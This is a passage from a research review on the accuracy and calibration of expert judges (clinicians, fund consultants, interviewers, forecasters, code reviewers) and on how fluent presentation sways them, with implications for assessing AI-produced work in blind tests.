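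Grove and colleagues again compared formulas with clinicians in 2000, using 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education and other fields. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. Grove and Meehl had already written in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that formulas almost always do as well as human judgment or better.

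So clinicians often matched the formula, and the usual gap was modest. More surprisingly, clinicians did worse relative to the formula when the file included an interview, even though the extra information should have helped. Perhaps they gave too much weight to the impression the person made and too little to duller facts that predicted more.

Part of the formula's advantage is consistency. A clinician who sees the same file on two days may reach different conclusions, while a formula always gives the same answer. In *Man vs Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg isolated this effect by building a formula for each clinician that imitated that clinician's judgments. He built the formulas without using the correct diagnoses, yet on average they were more accurate than the clinicians, because they applied the same approach without the day-to-day variation. The improvement was small, so inconsistency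 accounted for only a small part of the clinicians' errors.

When a weighted sum is more accurate than professionals who have the same file, the professionals were not making full use of the information in it. This doesn't suggest that a formula could grade a legal memo. Formulas need facts that someone can count and past cases with known outcomes, and clinicians often supply those facts, for instance by rating how withdrawn a patient seems.

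A long career is weak evidence that an expert judges well. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more education or experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen clinician with more experience would be a better judge than one with less about 53% of the time. An update with 6,685 clinicians from later studies put the difference at 0.16. In a systematic review of medical practice, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) found that only 2% of evaluations showed performance rising with years in practice on every outcome. They concluded that doctors who had practised longer might be at risk of giving lower-quality care, though that could reflect out-of-date training rather than poor judgment.

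### Choosing fund managers

Pension funds, universities and charities hire outside firms to invest their money, so their staff have to judge other professionals. Goyal and Wahal followed 3,400 of these *plan sponsors* from 1994 to 2003 in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (2008). The sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently done much better than the market, but this advantage disappeared after the hiring. According to Steve LeCompte's summary of a 2006 draft, which covered 8,204 hirings, managers of domestic shares beat the market by 12.0% before being hired and by 0.7% afterwards. Goyal and Wahal also found that sponsors who replaced a manager would have earned about the same by keeping the one they fired.

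Investment managers with excellent recent results have usually been lucky as well as skilful, and the luck doesn't carry over. Luck matters a lot over the few years that a sponsor can observe. Suppose a manager is good enough to beat the market by one percentage point a year on average, while luck moves the result by about five points in a typical year. That manager still has about a 36% chance of trailing the market over three years.

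Many sponsors therefore pay investment consultants to recommend managers. The consultants meet the managers and study how they make decisions as well as their past returns. In *Picking winners* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez examined the recommendations that consultants made between 1999 and 2011 for funds investing in US shares. An average of 29 consultants took part each year, and by 2011 they held about 90% of the world market for such advice.

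The consultants also rated the managers on several qualities, and Jenkinson and colleagues examined which ratings went with recommendations. About a fifth of funds had any recommendation in a given year, and the average fund had less than one. Moving from the bottom to the top of the ranking for past returns added about half a recommendation. The same move for "soft" investment qualities, such as a capable portfolio manager and a consistent investment philosophy, added more than six. For service, which included the usefulness of the manager's reports, its presentations to consultants and the people who looked after the relationship, it added 1.2.

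The gap between 6 and 0.5 probably exaggerates how much the soft qualities mattered. The same consultants supplied both the ratings and the recommendations, and someone who already likes a manager will tend to call its philosophy consistent. Past returns came from a separate database, so this bias didn't inflate their apparent effect. But the consultants were clearly responding to much more than past returns.

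Consultants had some reason to look beyond past performance and seek funds with a sound method. IPE, a magazine for pension funds, reports that Jones and Martinez found past performance to be a guide to future returns only over "very short" periods. But choosing funds by their method did not work either. With every fund counted equally, recommended funds earned about 1% a year less than the others. With larger funds given more weight, there was no significant difference.

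Consultants may have been better judges than these returns suggest, because their advice affects the outcome. When a third of the consultants began recommending a fund, it grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. Large funds tend to move prices more when they trade, which lowers their returns, and the recommended funds were on average five times the size of the rest. Their size seems to explain the whole 1% shortfall. A consultant could therefore pick a good manager whose advantage shrank as clients' money came in. But even after allowing for size, Jenkinson and colleagues found no evidence that the recommendations helped investors beat the market.

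Bad luck cannot explain the consultants' results as it could an individual manager's, because good and bad luck should largely cancel out over 13 years and many hundreds of funds. Real skill at choosing should have shown up in the average. Bargains are unusually hard to find among US shares, so the consultants might have done better in other markets. *Virtual Reality* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the full recommendation lists of three leading consultants from 2006 to 2015. The British financial regulator had obtained the lists, which covered many kinds of investment. The recommended products earned 0.20% a year less than similar products that clients could have bought. About 52% of the recommended products beat the median product in their category over five years.

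The consultants reported much better figures. They claimed that their recommendations had earned an extra 1.73% a year on average, and one said that 88% of its recommended products had beaten their benchmarks over five years. Part of the difference came from comparing the products with benchmarks, which are market indexes. Before fees, the average professional product beat its index during this period, so a consultant who picked at random would also have had a good record. Cookson and colleagues found that products the consultants had told clients to leave beat their benchmarks by as much as the recommended products did. We can't measure the consultants' judgment without knowing how the rejected products performed, and the consultants did not publish that.

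Personal connections also affect who gets hired. *Choosing Investment Managers*, by Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, found that sponsors were more likely to hire managers they were connected to, and that connections affected hiring about as much as past performance did. The connected managers did not earn higher returns afterwards. A blind test would remove this bias, but judges could still prefer a well-written report.

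### Interviews and job performance

Employers have judged far more people than pension sponsors have, and psychologists have checked many hiring methods against later job performance. They usually measure a method's accuracy by the correlation between candidates' scores and their performance on the job. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means they rank everyone in the right order.

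Values in between are easier to interpret as the chance that, of two candidates picked at random, the one with the higher score turns out to be the better worker. With a correlation of 0, that chance is 50%. The table gives the chance for five common methods. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the correlations, and sets its own estimates beside those that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The last column is calculated from the newer estimates, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

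| Method | 1998 correlation | Revised correlation | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers against set criteria. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful. Both rely on an experienced person listening to a candidate, but structured interviews beat chance by more than twice as much. The results vary a lot between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten, the true correlation for unstructured interviews is slightly below zero or lower.

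The older estimates were higher mainly because of a statistical correction. Employers usually know the performance only of the people they hired. If they hired the top half of applicants on a test, those people's scores cover a narrow range, and the correlation between scores and job performance comes out too low. Researchers correct for this, and in that example the correction raises the correlation by 67%. But *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, explained that about 80% of the studies had tested people who already worked for the employer and had been hired by some other route. The range of their scores on the new test had hardly narrowed, so the proper correction was usually less than 10%, but researchers had applied the large correction to every study. Some psychologists still dispute the revision, especially for tests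 of mental ability, and argue that leaving out a correction is also a questionable choice.

Most of these studies measure job performance by a supervisor's rating, which is also an imperfect ground truth. A confident talker may impress both interviewers and supervisors, in which case the correlation between their ratings would overstate how well interviews identify people who do good work.

In 1979 the University of Texas Medical School at Houston accidentally created a test of its interviews. The Battalion (1979), a student newspaper at Texas A&M University, reported the dean's figure of 2,300 applicants for 150 places. The school interviewed about 800 applicants, ranked them, and chose its 150 students from the top 350. The state then told it to take 50 more. By then other schools had taken most of the good candidates, so the extra 50 came from near the bottom of the ranking.

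DeVaul and colleagues (1987) found no meaningful difference between the two groups in dropout rates, grades or clinical performance through medical school and the first year of work afterwards. Differences in academic record and background explained only 28% of the gap in the committee's original ratings, and DeVaul and colleagues attributed most of the rest to impressions from the interviews.

With only 50 students in one group, the study could have missed a small difference, but it had a fair chance of detecting an ordinary one. The two groups were about two and a half standard deviations apart in the rankings. If those rankings had predicted performance as well as a typical unstructured interview does, with a correlation of 0.19, the first group should have done better by nearly half a standard deviation. A comparison of 150 students with 50 would detect a gap of that size about four times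 in five. The finding applies only to the 800 people who reached the interview. The school had already rejected most applicants on paper, and it may well have been right to do so.

Researchers compared two groups of applicants to Yale's medical school who had ended up attending the same other schools. Yale had accepted 24 of them and rejected 27 after an interview. Its decisions were unrelated to how the students later performed. This comparison is smaller still, but people at the other schools were unlikely to know what Yale had decided or be influenced by it.

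Interviews have worked somewhat better at other medical schools. *The roles of personal interview and cognitive abilities at admission* reports that students with higher interview ratings were more likely to be among the top-rated in internal medicine six years later. The result barely reached statistical significance, and weakened when the researchers looked only at students whom several doctors had assessed. In *Comparison of communication skills between medical students admitted after interviews* (2012), students admitted after interviews did not communicate better with patients overall than students admitted on grades, but they had about a third of the odds of being among the worst. Interviews may help identify a few unsuitable applicants even if they are a poor way to rank the rest.

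### Forecasts and finished work

A forecast can be wrong even when the judge makes no mistake. Suppose half the variation in job performance comes from things nobody could know at the interview, such as who the new employee's manager will be. A perfect interviewer's ratings would then have a correlation of only 0.71 with job performance, and the interviewer would choose the better of two candidates 75% of the time. Compared with that limit, 64% for a structured interview is quite good.

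Forecasts look even worse when the event is rare. In *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, Large and colleagues (2016) found that patients assessed as high-risk had almost five times the odds of suicide of other patients. Over about five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 1.0% of the others. The assessments were informative, but about 19 in 20 high-risk classifications were false alarms.

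These limits apply less to someone judging a finished piece of work. Whether a proof holds depends on what is on the page, and a judge with enough knowledge and time can check every line. So the results from finance and hiring don't show how often an expert would be wrong about a proof, a program or a set of accounts. Experts judging such work can do much better than 64%, but they may not, because they may lack the time or the will to check, or may not know where to look.

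The studies of brain damage are a better guide, because the condition was already there or not and much better performance was possible. In Leli and Filskov's study, experienced clinicians got 58% right, while a formula using only the test scores got 83% right. The two studies of faking come closest to the problem of plausible work, because people tried to produce test results that looked like brain damage and the judges had to decide whether the damage was real. Heaton and colleagues' study is the more useful of the two because it included real patients.

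Code should be easier to judge than a brain injury, because a reader has the code itself and can usually run it, while a neuropsychologist must infer the state of a brain from test scores. But failed AI work may look far more convincing than the brain damage faked by children in the 1988 study. Those children were amateurs with almost no instructions, whereas developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of professional writing, and often on people's ratings of the systems' answers.

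Finished work also sometimes contains a forecast. An accountant can check the arithmetic in a business plan, but nobody can yet check whether customers will buy the product. Treatment plans and investment recommendations contain forecasts like this too. When experts approve such documents in a blind test, their accuracy is likely to be closer to that of the investment consultants, who also had reports and presentations to go on, than to that of experts checking a proof.

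## How confident experts are, and when the confidence is deserved

An expert who is often wrong can still be useful if he knows which of his verdicts to doubt. The organisers of a blind test could rely on the verdicts he feels sure of and ask someone with more time to check the rest. But this works only if he is right more often when he feels sure.

*Calibration* is the match between how sure judges are and how often they are right. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 financial reports for errors and says she is 90% sure of her verdict on 50 of them and 60% sure on the other 50. If she is well calibrated, she will be right on about 45 of the first group and about 30 of the second. If she is right on only 35 of the first group, her accuracy is 70%, and she is overconfident by 20 percentage points on that group.

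A judge can be well calibrated and still useless. Someone who flips a coin to decide whether each report contains an error, and always says he is 50% sure, is perfectly calibrated. A useful judge must also be more confident in the verdicts that are more likely to be right.

### Surer but hardly more accurate

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people a case file on a real young man, in four instalments. Eight were practising clinical psychologists and the others were psychology students. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about the man's behaviour and attitudes, choosing from five options, and estimated how likely they were to be right.

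The judges' average accuracy was 26% after the first instalment and 28% after the last, when guessing would have given 20%. Their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. The psychologists did not do significantly better than the students. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that more than 90% of the judges were overconfident by the end.

The judges' confidence roughly matched their accuracy when they knew almost nothing about the man. The later instalments described his childhood, education and time in the army, which made him easier to picture but barely helped the judges answer the questions.

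### Confidence in finance

Investment professionals receive far more feedback than Oskamp's judges did, since they can look up how their choices turned out. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2011) describes analyzing the results of advisers at one firm and showing the firm what he found. The firm, which managed money for very wealthy clients, gave him the yearly results of about 25 advisers over eight years. Kahneman ranked the advisers in each year and correlated the rankings for every pair of years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, the same people should have tended to rank near the top each year.

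The average of the 28 correlations was 0.01. With 25 advisers, any single correlation could easily be 0.2 by luck, but luck would rarely move the average of 28 by more than about 0.08. The result means that the firm, which based its bonuses mainly on these yearly results, was rewarding luck, though the advisers could all have been equally good. Kahneman told the executives and then the advisers, and neither group seemed disturbed. One executive later told Kahneman that he himself had done very well for the firm and that nobody could take that away from him.

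Törngren and Montgomery (2004), in *Worse Than Chance?*, asked stock-market professionals to predict their own errors as well as share prices. In two studies, 43 professionals and 63 laypeople forecast the prices of 20 shares thirty days ahead. Both groups expected the professionals' errors to be half the size of the laypeople's, but both groups' errors were about as large as they had predicted for the laypeople.

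The professionals picked the better performer of two shares only 40% of the time. They were probably judging the same shares over the same few weeks, so unexpected news about one company could have made most of them wrong at once. The 40% is therefore weak evidence that professionals are worse than chance, but it does not support their belief that they were much better than laypeople. They seem to have relied on detailed information about the companies without realising how little it predicted, while the laypeople mostly looked at past prices.

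People can also express confidence as a range. If a forecaster gives many ranges and is 80% sure of each, about eight in ten should contain the outcome. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 such ranges from senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, between 2001 and 2011. The executives forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Only 36.3% of their 80% ranges contained the actual return.

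That percentage depends heavily on the decade. The forecasts cover only about ten years of returns, including the 2008 crash, and one extreme year can fall outside almost everyone's range. The width of the ranges is better evidence. On average they spanned 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide. Even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of the returns fell inside the ranges. Usually only 5% to 8% of the people who received the survey answered it, and they may have been more confident than the rest.

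The executives did learn a little from their mistakes. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed those who answered the survey repeatedly and found that they widened their ranges after a miss, but the ranges remained far too narrow.

Overconfident people may still be right more often when they are more confident. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. The forecasters were badly overconfident, but an employer choosing among their forecasts would do much better with the ones they were certain about.

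How overconfident experts appear also depends on how researchers ask the question. *On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* reports that traders at a large bank were overconfident when they gave ranges but underconfident when they estimated probabilities. Judges in a blind test usually choose an option and perhaps say how sure they are, so the finance executives' figures probably overstate how overconfident such judges would be.

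Some psychologists have argued that overconfidence is partly a statistical artefact, and *Confidence in judgment* (Harvey, 1997) reviews the dispute. If people's confidence varies at random, chance will have raised it for some of the verdicts they feel surest of, and those verdicts will look overconfident. But the same randomness makes the least confident verdicts look underconfident, so it cannot easily explain why average confidence in Oskamp's study ended 25 points above average accuracy.

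### Making sense of random answers

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, used a human counterpart to RANDOM-PARRY, the program that replied to psychiatrists with sentences picked at random. They had 76 students each interview another student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grades for a particular semester. In one group, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewee secretly stopped giving real answers halfway through. From then on, the interviewee answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise.

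None of these interviews broke down. Afterwards, the interviewers rated from 1 to 4 whether they had got valuable information. The average was 3.31 for those who had received random answers, 3.00 for those who had asked the same kind of question and received honest answers, and 3.12 for those who could ask anything. The differences were not significant, so the random answers felt about as informative as real ones.

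The interviews also made the predictions worse. Each interviewer knew the student's previous grades, which alone correlated at 0.65 with the grades to be predicted. Predictions made after an interview correlated at only 0.31, compared with 0.61 when most of the same interviewers predicted the grades of a student they had not met. The interviewers were students, not professionals, and there were only seven sets of grades to predict. In a second study, people predicted grades about as accurately after watching a recorded interview as without one, so interviews may not always make predictions worse.

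In the second study, Dana and colleagues also told the 64 viewers that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had watched. Of the 32 who had seen an honest interview, 29 said it was honest, but so did 19 of the 32 who had seen a random one. The viewers could tell the difference to some extent, but they usually assumed that the answers made sense.

Kahneman's explanation fits the students, Oskamp's judges and the stock-market professionals. In his view, people usually feel confident because the facts they have form a coherent story that comes easily to mind, rather than because they have weighed the evidence. This can happen even when the facts are few and unreliable. An interviewer who hears an unexpected answer can revise her picture of the student to fit it, and find the new picture as convincing as the old one. A longer case file gives a judge more details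 to connect into a story.

When Kahneman was a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he and a colleague watched candidates for officer training carry a log over a wall, and felt certain who would make a good leader. Every few months the training school told them how the candidates had done, and their predictions were only slightly better than guesses. Yet they felt just as certain about the next group. Kahneman called this unwarranted confidence the *illusion of validity*.

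A judge will feel confident in a legal memo whose facts, argument and conclusion fit together, whether or not the cases it cites support the argument. If she has not looked up the cases, her confidence mainly shows that the memo is coherent.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Experts can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI.

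Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by 19%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a 20% saving is far outside the interval. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

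The developers' overall impression contradicted the times they had recorded for each task. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI. Each completed about 15 tasks, some of which took minutes and others hours, and nobody could reliably notice a 19% difference by comparing such varied tasks from memory. The developers could reasonably have said they couldn't tell, but they gave an estimate close to what they had expected beforehand.

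With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Some said that working this way took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

The same developers were much better at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. They had years of practice, and they found out how long a task took every time they finished one. They had no similar way to find out how long it would have taken without AI.

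The slowdown occurred with tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date. In a second trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

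More recent measurements show clear gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group did in eight. The study compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI, but because all participants worked on the same task, they couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best.

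METR has estimated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

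Developers who say AI saves them time are therefore much more likely to be right than in early 2025, because the tools have improved. There is little sign that people have become better at estimating the effect. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. Seven respondents claimed on at least two measures that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR was able to look at the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

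### When experts judge well

Weather forecasters show that experts can be well calibrated. In the 1970s, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler compared American forecasters' stated chances of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave a 70% chance, it rained about 70% of the time. A forecaster who always gave the yearly average chance of rain would also be well calibrated, but these forecasters could also tell which days were more likely to be wet.

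Weather forecasters' work makes it easier to learn how confident to be. They give a probability of rain every day and learn by the next day whether it rained. Their forecasts don't affect the rain, and similar weather patterns recur.

In 2009 Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein published a joint article on when to trust an expert's intuition. They had started from opposite positions, since Klein had spent years studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must be regular enough that what an expert can observe predicts the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn which signs predict it. They also agreed that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound.

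Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected many of the patients he diagnosed. When they fell ill, his diagnoses seemed correct.

Two experts in the same profession can get very different feedback. Kahneman gives the example of an anaesthetist, who has a better chance of developing good intuitions than a radiologist because the anaesthetist sees within minutes how a patient responds, while the radiologist may never learn whether the shadow on a scan was a tumour.

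In a 1992 article, the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions by how well researchers had found their experts to perform. Those who performed well included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and mathematicians. Those who performed poorly included clinical psychologists, stockbrokers, parole officers and people who select staff. Nurses, doctors and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others.

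Shanteau argued that the difference lay mainly in the tasks. Experts do well when the things they judge do not change, when similar problems recur, when they can break a problem into parts, and when feedback and objective analysis are available. They do badly when they have to predict human behaviour, when each case is unlike the last, and when they rarely learn the outcome. His lists come from a summary of earlier research, not an experiment, and several of these features tend to occur together, so the lists do not show which feature matters most.

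### Scoring a judge without the answers

It is hard to tell whether particular judges are good when nobody knows the right answers. Shanteau and the psychologist David Weiss proposed a way to score them in 2003. They reasoned that a good judge gives different scores to things that differ, and the same score to the same thing on another day. Their index divides the first ability by failures of the second:

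index = discrimination / inconsistency

One simple way to calculate the index is to have a judge score several pieces of work twice. Discrimination is the variance of the pieces' average scores. Inconsistency is the variance between the two scores for the same piece, averaged over all the pieces. Giving everything the same label can raise agreement between judges, but it doesn't raise this index, because it shows no discrimination.

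A judge who looks only at presentation can still do very well. In this invented example, two judges score four strategy memos out of ten on two days. One tries to assess the substance and finds it hard, while the other rewards polish.

| Memo | Judge of substance | Judge of polish |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 6, 8 | 8, 9 |
| Sound but plain | 6, 8 | 2, 3 |
| Unsound but polished | 2, 4 | 8, 9 |
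| Unsound and plain | 2, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Discrimination | 5.3 | 12 |
| Inconsistency | 2 | 0.5 |
| Index | 2.7 | 24 |

The judge of polish scores nine times as high, even though half the memos he likes are unsound. Polish is easy to see and looks the same on both days, whereas a judge who works through an argument twice may notice different problems each time. Weiss and Shanteau accepted that a high score, like high agreement between judges, does not prove expertise, although a low one counts against it. Four equally polished memos would expose the judge of polish, because he would give them all nearly the same score.

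### Code, proofs, strategy and therapy

Reviewing code meets the conditions for good intuition fairly well. Similar mistakes recur, and a crash shows up soon after someone runs the program. But reviewers get little feedback about the code they reject, since nobody goes on to use it, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. So they are probably better at predicting whether code runs than whether it is secure or easy to maintain. Reviewers do notice problems in AI-assisted work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after they adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. These figures don't count the problems that reviewers missed.

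Mathematicians often get slow feedback on their verdicts, because an error in a proof may go unnoticed for years. The delay matters little when a mathematician checks every line, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition. But a mathematician who skims a long proof in an hour relies on intuition, and may accept a step because it resembles steps that worked in other proofs.

A strategy memo meets neither condition. Companies rarely face the same decision twice, and the results arrive years later, when they also reflect the economy, the competition and how well the staff carried out the plan. If the managers reject the memo, nobody learns whether it would have worked. An experienced consultant can still check the costs and the size of the market, but her justified confidence about those may make her overconfident about the recommendation.

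Therapists can see within seconds whether a remark upset or comforted a client, so they can learn to predict those reactions. They have much less chance to learn which remarks help in the long run, because some clients stop coming without saying why, and many of those who recover would have recovered anyway. In a blind test, therapists who read two replies to a distressed person can probably tell which one the person would rather receive, but their opinion about which would do more good deserves much less trust.

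### From human work to AI work

Almost all the feedback today's experts have learned from was on work by people, so the cues they picked up may not mean the same thing in AI work.

Suppose a reviewer has learned that her colleagues' tidy code is correct 90% of the time and their untidy code is correct 40% of the time. She approves the tidy code, says she is 90% sure it is correct, and rejects the rest. If 80% of their code is tidy, she approves 80% of all their code. By coincidence, 80% of all their code is also correct (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8). She is well calibrated on the code she approves, and her approval rate gives the right impression of her colleagues' work.

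Now suppose an AI system always writes tidy code, which is correct 70% of the time. Using the same rule that served her well before, the reviewer approves all of it and is still 90% sure. A comparison of acceptance rates would put the AI ahead of her colleagues, 100% to 80%, although their code is correct more often, 80% of the time.

AI work can also look worse than it is. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that AI agents in 2025 often got a program's main function right but left out documentation and tests, or broke the project's style rules. A reviewer who had learned to associate careless presentation with careless thinking might have rejected code that mostly worked.

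Experts can learn new cues when feedback is quick. A programmer who works with an AI system every day will discover some of its typical mistakes within weeks, although the next version may make different ones. Someone who assesses strategy memos might wait years to find out whether a memo was sound, and by then the system that wrote it will be obsolete.

Even a reviewer who has learned how AI systems fail cannot fully use that knowledge in a blind test, because she does not know which pieces are AI work. She can check every piece for both human and AI mistakes, which takes longer, or rely on cues that may not apply to the piece she is judging.

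## How fluent writing and good presentation sway judges

A reviewer can assess *surface features* most quickly. These are the properties she can see without checking the substance, such as length, fluency, layout and a confident tone. She can see within a minute that a forty-page report is well written, but she may have to trace the data and redo the calculations to find out whether its sales forecast is sound.

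Relying on surface features makes some sense when people wrote the work, because polished writing takes skill and time, and someone who has both often does careful analysis too. But polish is useful evidence only to the extent that it is more common in good work than in bad. Suppose half of the reports by a firm's analysts are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones are polished. A polished report is then sound 73% of the time, so polish is quite informative. Now suppose an AI system's reports are also sound half the time, but 98% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones are polished. A polished report from this system is sound only 51% of the time, so the reader learns almost nothing from its polish.

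Some people have always been able to produce polished work that lacks substance, and the best-known study of how audiences react to them is more than fifty years old.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In the early 1970s, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly recruited an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, and had him lecture on a subject he knew nothing about, "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He spoke for an hour, with warmth and jokes, and took questions for half an hour. The lecture consisted of double talk, invented words, contradictions and references to unrelated topics. The 55 people who heard him, over three sessions, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. Armstrong (1980) recounts in *Unintelligible Management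 Research and Academic Prestige* that they found the lecture clear and stimulating, and that none of them realised it was nonsense.

Most of these people probably knew little game theory, so they were more like a manager reading a technical report than an expert judging work in her own field. The study also had no comparison group that heard a real lecture. Naftulin and colleagues wrote that satisfied students may have only an illusion of having learned. But Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, pointed out that nobody had tested the audience or asked them whether they had learned anything.

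In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad finally asked students whether they had learned anything from Dr. Fox's lecture. They showed the original film to several groups and tried to eliminate the high ratings, as Kurtz (2014) describes in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*. They left out the flattering introduction, reversed the wording of the questions in case people were inclined to agree, warned students about that inclination, and showed the film to graduate students who had studied game theory. The students still rated Dr. Fox favourably, but almost all of them said they had learned nothing.

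The students enjoyed a talk that they knew was empty, so their high ratings would mislead only someone who took them as a measure of teaching. The psychiatrists who read PARRY's random replies also noticed that something was wrong, but their answers showed it only when the question was specific enough. A general question such as "Which of these is better?" lets judges reward whatever pleased them, even when they could have answered a narrower question more usefully.

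The original lecture had no content, so it could not show how judges weigh delivery against content. Ware and Williams brought the actor back to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Three were lively, with humour and enthusiasm, and three were flat. In each style, one lecture made 26 substantive points, one made 14 and one made 4, and the actor replaced the missing points with stories, unrelated examples and circular discussion. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it, and took a 26-question test.

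| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

Removing most of the content cut the rating by 14 points when the actor's delivery was flat, but by only 4 points when it was lively. The 4-point drop was not statistically significant, though with about 35 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Still, the students were clearly less sensitive to missing content when the actor was entertaining.

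The test scores make the students' ratings look more reasonable. Students also scored higher after lively lectures, and those who saw the lively lecture that covered 4 points did exactly as well as those who saw the flat one that covered 26. If a lecture's purpose is to help students learn, a student who rated these two about equally was not wrong. Ware and Williams cautioned that the lively lectures may have made students try harder on the test rather than learn more.

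Judges also pay more attention to content when they have a reason to. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, describes a later experiment in which Williams and Ware told some students about a test before the lecture and others only afterwards. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed data from two studies that varied the incentive to learn, separating the ratings into five qualities. In the condition most like a real class, lively delivery raised only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content raised the ratings of his knowledge. When students had no incentive, delivery affected all five ratings, and affected them more than content did. A judge who is paid a flat fee for each comparison, and whose verdict nobody will check, is more like the students with no incentive.

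### Feeling that one has understood

Fluent delivery can also change how much people think they have learned. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed people a short video in which an instructor either spoke fluently or slumped, looked away and read haltingly from notes. People who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but they remembered no more than the people who saw the halting version.

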